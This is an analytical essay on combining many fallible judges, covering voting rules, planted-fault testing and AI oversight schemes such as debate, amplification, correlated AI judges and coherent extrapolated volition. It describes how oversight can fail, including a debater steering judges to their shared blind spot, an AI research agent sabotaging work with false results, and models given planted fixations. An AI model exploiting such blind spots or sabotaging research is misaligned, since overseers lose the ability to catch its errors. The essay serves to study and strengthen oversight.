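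The method worked well on questions where some people knew more than others. Over 490 items, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT's news office that people who have no idea what others think may predict 50%, and that the method then returns the majority's answer.

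The surprisingly popular method had its most striking success with the prices of artworks. Professionals are reluctant to guess that an unfamiliar work is expensive, since most works are not. For a $100,000 work, the average professional correctly judged the price to be above $30,000 about 30% of the time, and a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected for this because it required only about a quarter of the votes, instead of half, to choose the higher price.

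The evidence from forecasting is weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the method with majority voting on 216 football games, 110 American election races and 465 basketball games. Among people with tested or evident knowledge of the subject, the method was right on 60.2% of the football games, 82.7% of the races and 67.3% of the basketball games, compared with 59.0%, 79.6% and 65.9% for the majority. The combined lead is only 12.5 events out of 791 (counting a tie as half), which could easily be luck. Among all participants in the football study, the method did worse than the majority.

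AI panels have gained even less from the surprisingly popular method. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests, it did not consistently beat majority voting. On 35 very hard questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models could predict each other's votes much better than they could judge what was true, but few seemed able to give the right answer and also predict that the others would miss it. In Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code reviews, and the method and its variants were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The method and its variants gave better estimates of how likely each verdict was to be correct, so they may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to check than for replacing the vote.

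If the five reviewers on a small safety panel expect 90% approval on average, a single objection lowers actual approval to 80%, and the method selects rejection. It then works like a veto and blocks as many sound proposals as a veto would. It also can never overturn a unanimous verdict, because an answer with no votes cannot be more popular than predicted. The underlying limit, which Prelec and colleagues acknowledge, is that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

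Checking the reasons behind a split vote has the same limitation. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged several AI agents' reasoning into a tree and had another model compare the evidence at each point where the agents diverged. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, this method recovered the right answer 65% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 82% on harder competition problems. A majority vote gets all of these cases wrong by definition. The agents were small models, but the approach seems promising for panels that disagree. But when every reviewer overlooks vibration for the same reason, the method has no disagreement to examine.

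### Planting known faults

The most direct test is to give the panel proposals that the company knows to be bad. The company might take a sound design, introduce one dangerous change and submit it with the ordinary proposals. If the panel misses a share *x* of such faults, it catches all of *m* planted ones with probability (1 − *x*)ᵐ, which is below 5% whenever *x* is more than about 3/*m*. A panel that catches all 60 planted faults therefore has a miss rate below about 5% for faults of that kind, with 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 300 planted faults without a miss. If the panel misses one, the limit rises from 3/*m* to about 4.7/*m*.

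Five independent reviewers with vetoes would miss 0.006% of bad proposals, but to confirm a rate that low the company would need about 47,000 planted faults, too many to be practical. A much smaller test can quickly reveal whether the real rate is much higher. If the planted faults are a fair sample of real dangers, a panel with a 5% blind spot has only a 4.6% chance of catching all 60.

A fair sample of faults is hard to get, because the engineers who plant them may have learned from the same textbook as the reviewers. If so, they may plant leaks, wrong valves and overheated seals but no vibration faults. The five reviewers, each with a veto, would then catch all 60 faults more than 99.9% of the time, and their 5% blind spot would remain. The railway-signalling experiment showed that reviewers can be good at finding some kinds of planted fault and miss nearly all of others, so success with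 one kind is a poor guide to success with another.

The company should take the faults it plants from sources the reviewers did not shape, such as accidents at other companies and reports from specialists in other fields, and sort them by suspected cause. Sixty faults for each of five causes would give a 5% limit for each cause, whereas 300 mixed faults would give a 1% overall limit that might hide a failure on one cause. Some of the planted proposals should be sound, to measure how often the panel blocks proposals it should approve.

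Reviewers should not know which proposals are tests, and someone outside the panel must keep a list of them so that no deliberate fault reaches the plant. The company should also read the reasons for each objection. If a reviewer stops a design with a vibration problem because the paint is the wrong colour, the panel has blocked it by luck and still can't recognise the danger. The company can test AI reviewers more thoroughly, because it can give them thousands of cases and repeat the test whenever a model changes.

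### Outcomes and other kinds of check

Planted faults test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, but real outcomes can reveal others. The company can ask each reviewer to forecast the probability of an observable event, such as a leak within a year, and later compare the forecasts with what happened. If the reviewers agree that each of 200 approved changes has a 2% chance of causing a leak, they should expect about four leaks. If sixteen occur, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because the chance of sixteen or more is below one in 100,000 if the forecasts are right and the leaks are unrelated. The company could then look for what the leaks have in common and might find that they all involve pipes near a compressor.

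This works even when all five forecasts are identical, because the answer comes from the plant and not from anyone who shares the reviewers' training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five models in this way on 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. The models tended to agree, but no method of combining their answers did better than chance.

Outcomes take time to appear, and the worst ones are rare and dangerous to wait for. The company can instead score forecasts of small leaks and abnormal readings, provided that these have the same causes as the accidents it fears. It also sees the outcomes of only the proposals it approves. Those include every flawed proposal that the panel missed, but if the panel blocked a sound one, the company will never see that it would have worked.

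Some judgements can't be checked against a later outcome, and the best available test may be to compare the panel with people outside it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other as much as the humans did, but their agreement with the humans was only 58% to 66% as strong as the humans' agreement with each other. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion that had a verifiable answer. Someone who checked only whether the AI judges agreed with each other would have missed the gap on the subjective criteria. The company can use such a comparison to find judgements that need a closer look, though it can't determine from the comparison alone which group is right.

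Where a physical or mathematical check is possible, it can prevent more errors than adding many reviewers. Suppose the company runs each approved design on a test rig with vibration sensors, and the rig catches 80% of the dangers in the blind spot and passes 95% of sound designs. In the basic case, a proposal with five approvals has a 7.8% chance of being bad. If it also passes the rig, the chance falls to 1.8%. The rig reduces the share of bad proposals that get through from 5.0% to 1.0%, while adding fifteen reviewers instead would leave it at 5.0%.

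For the software that controls a valve, the check might be a proof that a computer verifies step by step. The computer does not skip a case because it looks routine, as all five reviewers might. But the proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. If the engineers assume that a pipe never vibrates, the real pipe may still break even though the proof is valid. The company therefore needs someone to check the assumptions against the plant, preferably by measurement.

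Repeating a mathematical check on the same machine also leaves some risk of error that further repetitions can't remove. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a test cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. Each round wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month in an ordinary computer's memory. After about 21 rounds, that fault is the larger risk, and further rounds barely reduce the total. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors removes nearly all of the risk from this fault.

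## AI oversight schemes that rely on many fallible judges

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. As these systems become more capable, their work becomes harder to check directly, so several proposals combine many imperfect judgements, by humans, AI models or both, into a verdict meant to be reliable. The proposals work well against some kinds of error, but none protects against every flaw the judges might share.

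### Voting among copies of one agent

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016, as part of a plan for building strong AI systems out of weaker ones. Under the plan, many copies of an agent work together on a task too hard for one copy. This makes failures more common, because a single bad copy may spoil the result. If each copy fails 1% of the time and a task needs ten copies, the group fails 9.6% of the time. If ten such groups then combine for a harder task, they fail 63% of the time.

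Reliability amplification replaces each copy with three. The three confer, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. One of the proposals with the most approvals is then picked at random. If only one copy is faulty, the two sound copies can outvote it, so the three fail only when at least two are faulty, which happens 0.03% of the time. A group of ten trios fails 0.3% of the time. If three versions of each group then vote by the same procedure, the combination of ten groups fails about 0.03% of the time instead of 63%.

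For this to work, the sound copies have to recognise each other's proposals as good. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will usually propose three different answers, and if they can't tell good answers from bad, the failure rate stays at 1%. The copies also need to be about equally able, since a faulty copy that is much cleverer than the others might persuade them to accept something harmful.

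The scheme also assumes that the copies fail independently. Christiano describes the agent as a random draw that is sound with probability 99% and harmful with probability 1%, whatever the input. In the chemical company notation, *t* is 1% for every case. If the agent instead fails every time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, its overall failure rate is the same, but all three copies fail together and voting doesn't help. On an input that fools each copy 80% of the time, a vote among three is wrong 90% of the time even if the sound copies always recognise each other, as expected from the one-half result.

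### Inputs that fool every copy

Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He measures success by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. An agent that fails on one input in a billion may still be insecure if an attacker can easily find that input.

He proposed a method called meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. Suppose a certain three-word phrase makes every copy fail. One copy might see only the first word and answer questions about it, while another learns that the phrase has three words, each of which some other copy can describe. Together they may work out what the phrase means without any of them reading all of it. An attacker can no longer just send the phrase, and would have to find an input that leads the copies to produce it themselves. If each round makes an attack several times harder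 to find, repeated rounds might make attacks too hard to find.

Meta-execution is supposed to deal with misleading arguments in a similar way. The copies check whether each step of an argument follows from the ones before, rather than judging whether the argument feels convincing. A persuasive style would then give an argument no advantage, but the copies would still accept an argument that relied on a false premise they all believed. Splitting a problem up can also hide an error like the one with the seal, where the danger appears only when someone considers pressure and temperature together.

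Christiano presented the method as a research idea and was most uncertain about whether it could work at all. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still thought the basic approach plausible. He also expected the method to fail for an agent that ordinary inputs often fool. At the chemical company, 5% of bad proposals fall in the panel's blind spot, so the panel can be fooled without anyone searching for an attack.

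### Deferring to a human when models disagree

Another approach uses disagreement as a reason to ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI system that learns to act as a particular human would. The system considers many models of the human, each of which gives a probability for every action the human might take. When the human acts, models that gave that action a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight. The system ignores models whose weight has become negligible and treats the rest as plausible.

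The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the system asks the human to act. Suppose three plausible models give a 60%, 50% and 90% chance that an engineer would open a valve, and so a 40%, 50% and 10% chance that the engineer would leave it closed. The system opens the valve with probability 50%, leaves it closed with probability 10%, and asks the engineer with probability 40%.

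Any plausible model can thus block an action. If a fourth model predicts that the engineer would never open the valve here, the system won't open it either, and will ask the engineer 90% of the time. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the system never takes an action on its own more often than the human would take it. Cohen and colleagues' main result is that an event that would be unlikely enough if the human always acted stays unlikely when the system acts. The system also asks for help less often as it learns.

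This guarantee doesn't need the models' errors to be independent. It holds even if all the models but one share the same flaw, as long as the remaining one is correct and stays plausible. The chance that the system ever drops the correct model is at most *α* divided by that model's starting weight, where *α* is the threshold below which the system ignores a model. In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, a travel agent sends a restaurant team four yes-or-no preferences for each client. There are about half a million possible models of the agent, and *α* is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the correct one is at most about five in a billion.

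The toy example assumes that the list includes the correct model, but a real engineer may not match any of the models. Suppose the engineer keeps a valve closed whenever the pipe near it vibrates, but every model uses only pressure and temperature. The models may then all predict that the engineer would open the valve, and the system will open it without querying the engineer. A longer list makes this less likely. However, with ten times as many equally weighted models, *α* has to be ten times smaller to give the same protection, so the system keeps more models and requests help more often. The guarantee also compares the system only with the human it imitates, so if the engineer ignores vibration too, a perfect imitator will repeat the mistake.

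### Debate before a human judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems, both trained to win, argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honest argument the best strategy.

Debate lets a judge settle questions that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose one AI system, Alice, presents a safety calculation with 1,024 steps, and another, Bob, disputes the result. Bob says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten choices the judge checks the single step that remains. If both systems play well, the verdict should be the one the judge would have reached by checking all 1,024 steps.

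Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm, because several people can check the disputed step and vote. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because more judges with the same training would make the same ones. Suppose human judges wrongly accept 1% of false steps, and the ones they accept all involve vibration. Alice needs only one false step to reach a false conclusion, and she can make it a step about vibration. Even if Bob finds the error and leads the debate straight to it, the judge will still rule for Alice. The judges' failure rate on steps picked at random is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail on steps that a skilled debater has picked.

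Irving asks two questions about the safety of such schemes. The first is whether the full calculation would be safe with all its human answers, and the second is whether training for debate produces the same result. A scheme can fail on the first question because of systematic human bias, before the second arises. He considers this a big issue, particularly for organisations that plan to use such methods to automate safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

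*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. The argument requires that the agent has become good at debate, that success in debate implies honesty, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Biased judges undermine the link between success and honesty because they sometimes reward false claims. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

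Experiments with human judges may also have made such schemes look better than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods help. It found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Tolerating errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests a change to the rules of debate. It assumes the judges are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may replace the judges' answers on up to a share *ε* of the questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

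Suppose the questions are the 1,024 steps, all with equal weight, and *ε* is 1%. Bob may then change any ten answers. A single chain of reasoning fails, because one changed answer breaks it. Alice could win with eleven arguments that share no steps, if each is enough to prove the claim, because Bob can break only ten. For example, she might support a calculation with measurements and the records of similar pipes.

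The rule therefore tolerates any errors, including ones that all the judges share, as long as they affect at most a fraction *ε* of the questions. If the judges are wrong about vibration and 5% of the questions involve vibration, the guarantee no longer holds with *ε* set at 1%. Bob can't list in advance which of all possible questions he rejects, so the post suggests making a frozen copy of him, asking the copy about each question, and checking random samples to confirm that it doesn't reject too many.

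The harder problem is choosing which set of questions to measure the share against. Questions about vibration might make up 0.5% of those engineers normally face but 60% of those on which debates end. If *ε* is 1% of normal questions, Bob may reject every answer about vibration, and Alice can't establish any claim that depends on one, even if the claim is true. If *ε* is 1% of the questions on which debates end, Bob can't reject all those answers, but the company must assume that judges are wrong on at most 1% of these unusual questions, and their record on normal ones doesn't support that assumption.

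A reader of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise *ε* until the system can no longer make progress, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest error rate at which the system can still make progress, which may be smaller than the judges' actual error rate. The respondent conceded that the second method "isn't amazing".

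### Judges that resemble the model they judge

When AI models replace the human judges, they may share flaws with the author of the work as well as with one another. Suppose an AI designer writes the chemical company's proposals, and 50 of every 1,000 bad drafts have a vibration problem that the reviewers can't detect. If the designer catches 90% of the other problems before submitting the drafts but knows nothing about vibration, 145 bad proposals reach the panel, including all 50 with the vibration problem. Five reviewers with vetoes now miss 34% of the bad proposals they receive instead of 5%. The company has no more accidents than before, but the panel prevents far fewer of them because the designer has already removed most of the problems the reviewers could have caught.

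Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect a similar problem when AI agents do alignment research. Training rewards the agents for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that shared weights, data and training may make AI agents' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. Even sound studies can then lead to overconfidence if someone counts ten that share an assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing forms of debate may not work because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

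In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. For multiple-choice questions it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. The measure corrects for expected agreement because accurate models often agree just by being right. With four options, two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.3% of questions by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a similarity of only 0.07. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 65.3% by chance, so the same observed agreement would give a similarity of 0.74.

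Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A company that asks an AI judge to pick the best of several AI designers may therefore get the one whose errors the judge is least able to detect. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Very hard questions and faulty answer keys may explain some of this trend, as with Kim and colleagues' results on wrong answers. However, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had different knowledge.

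MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the problem more directly. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues studied activation oracles, which are AI models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. They used models with a planted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines, and built an oracle from each. Each oracle often missed the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. Tests with 20 models that had been given secret words showed the same pattern. In this case, an oracle built from a different model can detect what the first one misses, but this remedy would not help with a fixation that every available model has.

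### Judging safety research

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, 19 models saw 92 pairs of safety research proposals and predicted which one in each pair an experienced researcher had rated higher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues put the figure for human experts at 77%. None of the other 18 models did clearly better or worse than guessing, and the lowest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on 41%.

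With so few pairs, the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically agree with about 60% of the labels. Fable 5's overall score is therefore weak evidence of skill, but its 69% score on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions is harder to attribute to luck.

Thirteen models that were each right 60% of the time would be right 77% of the time by majority vote if their errors were independent, which matches the human figure. But most of the models tested shared a bias on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did not follow this instruction. When they could see the question, 16 of the 19 models agreed with fewer than half of the labels on these pairs.

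The table compares the average model with a majority vote of all 19. The vote's figures are calculated on the generous assumption that the models are equally good, all pairs within each column are equally hard, and the models' errors are otherwise independent.

| | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) | All 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, question shown | 54% | 33% | 50% |
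| Vote of 19, question shown | 64% | 7% | 53% |
| Average model, question hidden | 54% | 47% | 53% |
| Vote of 19, question hidden | 65% | 40% | 60% |

When the models see the question, the vote gains ten percentage points on the 74 pairs but loses 26 points on the others, where it makes a common mistake nearly certain. Hiding the question from a single model helps as much overall as adding 18 more models. Doing both brings agreement to 60%, but real models would probably do worse because they also share other errors.

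Models are good at some kinds of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems on which they had to design experiments, learn from the results and try again. To reach the same score, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as the best human expert. But these models could use experimental results to correct their wrong guesses, and a model that ranks proposals has no such results to learn from.

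The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it measures how often researchers agreed, not how often they were right. If two equally accurate researchers err independently and agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. If they share errors, they could agree just as often and be much less accurate. Baig and colleagues drew on only ten researchers, from two organisations, and one of them supplied about 40% of the labels. The researchers discussed their ratings in pairs, so Baig and colleagues sensibly guarded against copying by checking each label against ratings from people who had not taken part in that discussion. This can't remove assumptions common among safety researchers. If most of them overrate a fashionable technique, a model that judges it correctly will lose marks.

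The labels also cover only the clearest cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and gave ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers, and one of the researchers agreed it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. A better test of both the models and the researchers would be to carry out some of the rejected proposals along with the preferred ones and compare the results, though this would cost far more than collecting opinions, and people would still have to judge which results mattered.

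## Extrapolated people as the last reviewers

Unlike the oversight schemes described so far, which take their judges as they are, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give the final say to people as they might become. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more and thought longer, and would act where those predicted wishes agree. The improved people would exist only in the AI's predictions, so this review panel would have billions of members who all come from one source.

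### The rule for "yes" and "no"

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B, since Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation means working out a volition from what is known about the person. CEV extrapolates what people would want if they knew more facts, thought faster and better, were more the people they wish they were, and did all this together, because opinions formed alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide. The third condition matters when people disown their motives. If Fred plans to kill an enemy out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.

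Three quantities describe how far the AI can trust a result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he could not understand a very distant wish.

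The wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each side's weight were its numbers times its strength, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to outweigh the 60%.

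The AI should give objections more weight than endorsements, being "conservative about saying 'yes'" and listening carefully for "no". It needs less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, and distance and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. For a review panel, this rule would lie between a majority check and a veto. One objector can't stop a proposal, but a large enough minority can, and how large depends on what the proposal would do.

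Yudkowsky had second thoughts about this rule within two days and left them in the paper. CEV is meant as a first step, and its most important use is to ask people what should replace it. If replacing it takes near-unanimous agreement, humanity may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. A rule that requires compromise is also very hard to abolish when abolishing it takes compromise. He therefore moved the rule to a possible later stage and would allow it in the first one only if it did not get in the way of better rules. The worry is reasonable, but the change removes protection where an error would matter most, because the decision to replace the whole procedure affects every later decision and might now need only a sufficiently strong win.

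### The Last Judge

CEV also has a possible final check. Before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, a "Last Judge", as Yudkowsky calls someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, 1 for "proceed" or 0 for "stop". The answer is so short because the programmers may switch the AI off but are not supposed to shape the future to their own taste. If the judge could send back comments, the programmers could revise the design until the outcome suited them.

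Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes the same trade-off. Without a check, an unforeseen fault might destroy the world, but whoever sees the result of a check will be tempted to override it. The article suggests putting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, meaning "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. It also advises against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI, because a simpler system would be easier to get right.

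The Last Judge holds a true veto, but Yudkowsky was unsure whether the procedure would need such a judge. He expected a future theory of safe AI to show which checks are sufficient, and noted that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely.

### Billions of reviewers, one procedure

The objection from shared flaws has three premises.

1. One procedure produces every extrapolated person, starting from a model of a real one.
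2. The procedure contains choices that affect everyone, such as what counts as thinking better. A mistaken choice changes all the extrapolated people in the same direction.
3. Some mistakes of this kind lead them to approve an outcome that the real people, correctly extrapolated, would reject.

If all three hold, billions of people provide no more protection against such a mistake than one person would. A veto has the same limit when its reviewers share a blind spot, because adding more of them doesn't reduce the risk of an error they all miss.

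The first premise is part of the design. The second is true of only some mistakes. If the AI misreads one person's memories, the error affects only that person, and the others can outvote them. The third premise needs more care, because a mistake in the procedure may equally make people object. Where objecting is easy, a mistake that produces baseless objections will usually cause a false block. The dangerous mistakes are those that silence objections or produce confident approval.

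An example that Yudkowsky uses for another purpose shows how agreement could be meaningless. Someone could replace Fred with a potted plant in the model, read the movements of its leaves, and call the result Fred's extrapolated volition. If the procedure replaced everyone with the same plant, their extrapolated volitions would cohere perfectly without reflecting what any of them wanted.

A more realistic fault came to light in a rule for combining people's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a parliament in which delegates bargain on behalf of different views. In his original version, each delegate would have a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining failed. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing what follows. Suppose 99% of people would use such power to create a future worth 1 to everyone, while 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For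 the 99%, a failure to agree is then worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

A future worth nothing to them would be better than the hell, so their delegates would gain by handing the entire future to the 1% in return for a promise not to create it. The vote could be unanimous, with every delegate representing its people faithfully. A person found this problem by examining the rule, and more delegates would not have exposed it.

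Even a perfect procedure would preserve other flaws, because they come from human psychology. Perhaps evolution has left nearly everyone caring less about strangers than about relatives, and no amount of knowledge or thought would change this. For related reasons, Dale and Saad doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that human preferences are the right thing to align AI with. They also point out that some people are sociopaths and sadists.

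Arbital keeps the two apart when it considers what would happen if 90% of people were selfish at heart. It stipulates that any reasonable extrapolation would find them so. They might approve of a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. Arbital's suggested safeguard is a second vote:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out what they agree on.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, who may only approve or reject the result.
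3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's thinking that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The extrapolated contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The second vote changes whom the AI extrapolates but not how, so a mistake in the extrapolation method would affect the contributors as well as everyone else. The vote would catch selfishness that is common in the public if it is rare among the contributors, but not if it is common among them too.

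### Advice for people who are badly wrong

CEV was itself meant to address errors that people don't know they are making. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine al-Qaeda programmers who have solved all the technical problems of building a superintelligence. They are sincere, cautious and afraid of ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American programmer, whom they consider wicked, to keep even that person from ruining it.

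Telling the American to follow the Qur'an is useless, because the American would refuse. Useful advice has to make sense to someone whose convictions are deeply mistaken, and the programmers should follow it themselves, since their own convictions may be the mistaken ones. On Yudkowsky's account, they would tell the American to extrapolate their current judgement instead of trusting it. They would also want the whole world included, because they could hardly persuade the American to include only Muslims. To follow their own advice, the programmers must not peek at the result to make sure that humanity turns out Islamic.

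This is a good test of values on which the two sides differ. Neither can build its own creed into the AI, so an error that only one side makes gets no special protection. It is a weaker test of beliefs they share. If both assume that a complete reading of the brain captures everything that matters about a person, each will base its advice to the other on that assumption, and both will accept the advice. The exercise corrects for the programmers' opinions about what is good but does not check the code that turns a brain reading into a wish.

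Yudkowsky answers that the first procedure only has to be good enough to ask people what procedure they would prefer, and they can then correct it. This would work for a fault that the extrapolated people can see. If the AI gives too much weight to quick reactions, for instance, people who have thought about it may well ask for less. But if the fault removes whatever would have led them to notice it, they will endorse the procedure and its successor will inherit the fault. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind this, provided that people would be glad to live under any of them, but a faulty procedure would put that in doubt.

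### A judge that fails along with the plan

The Last Judge is supposed to catch whatever the procedure misses. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg considers a version in which an extrapolated person controls the off switch. He argues that this judge may fail for the same reason as the plan.

In his main example, the programmers extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto. Their procedure relies on an unexamined and false assumption about what kind of thing a human mind is, so it extrapolates something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind is intelligent and understands exactly what has gone wrong. It dislikes the plan but approves it, because it knows that it does not derive from a human and is therefore unwilling to interfere with anything humans have begun. The real Steve can't help, because he never saw the mistake; if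 he had, he would not have joined the project. The AI has no reason to object either, because its goal comes from the mistaken definitions.

The scruple that keeps this mind from objecting is rather contrived. It is just as easy to imagine a mind that would press the switch as soon as it learned of the mistake. The example doesn't show that such a failure is likely, but Cederborg only needs it to be possible, because he is arguing against relying on the judge for safety.

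A judge who sometimes fails along with the plan can still be worth having. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan contains a fatal mistake. A judge who independently overlooks one fatal mistake in ten would reduce the risk of launching a bad AI to 1%. If half of the fatal mistakes also disable the judge, the risk is

0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055

or 5.5%. That is better than no judge, but five and a half times the risk that the programmers would expect if they assumed independence. Cederborg accepts that a judge may help, and compares one to a seat belt, which becomes dangerous when the driver thinks it protects against everything.

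A second argument concerns a safeguard the programmers might add, which requires the extrapolated person to approve of the extrapolation that produced them. Cederborg describes a possible result called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement strongly favours minds like this. Steve, properly extrapolated, might reject any procedure that favours such minds. The requirement would then exclude that version of Steve because of his objection, and Dave would represent him instead.

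The same filter tends to remove anyone who sees a problem that the judge and the plan share. Suppose there are 100 ways to extrapolate Steve, and 80 of the resulting minds understand that the assumption is mistaken while 20 do not. All 20 approve of their own extrapolation. Only eight of the 80 approve of theirs, because it rests on the same assumption. Requiring approval therefore raises the share of minds that miss the problem from 20% to 71% (20 of the 28 that pass).

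CEV contains a requirement of this kind, since Yudkowsky wants people extrapolated as they would wish to be. But the harm depends on how the programmers respond to a refusal. If they discard the mind that refused and try another, they select for minds that don't see the problem. If the first refusal stops the project, the requirement works as a veto, used by the minds that understand the problem.

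### Making the check less dependent on the procedure

The most direct remedy is to use a judge who has not been extrapolated. The judges that Yudkowsky and Arbital describe appear to be ordinary living people, so the story of Steve's misshapen double does not apply to them. A living person would notice if the predicted future contained nothing but paperclips. Cederborg replies that probably no human understands extrapolation well enough for their approval of a procedure to mean much. That is a strong point about approving procedures, but the Last Judge has the easier job of looking at an outcome.

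However, the judge sees only the AI's predictions, as the AI presents them. If the AI has a mistaken idea of what makes people content, it may show the judge a world of apparently contented people. The judge then has the same problem as the chemical company's reviewers when the inspection report is wrong. Arbital also warns that looking carries some danger, because the predicted future might contain things that would damage or manipulate a present-day mind.

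Using several different procedures would help against faults they don't share. Suppose there is a 4% chance that every procedure rests on the same false assumption, and that each otherwise has an independent 6% chance of failing. A single procedure fails 9.8% of the time. If the AI may act only when three procedures all approve, and a failed procedure always approves, a bad plan gets through about 4.0% of the time. Adding more procedures would barely lower that rate. Cederborg makes the same point without figures, noting that the judge and the plan may use different procedures built on the same unexamined idea.

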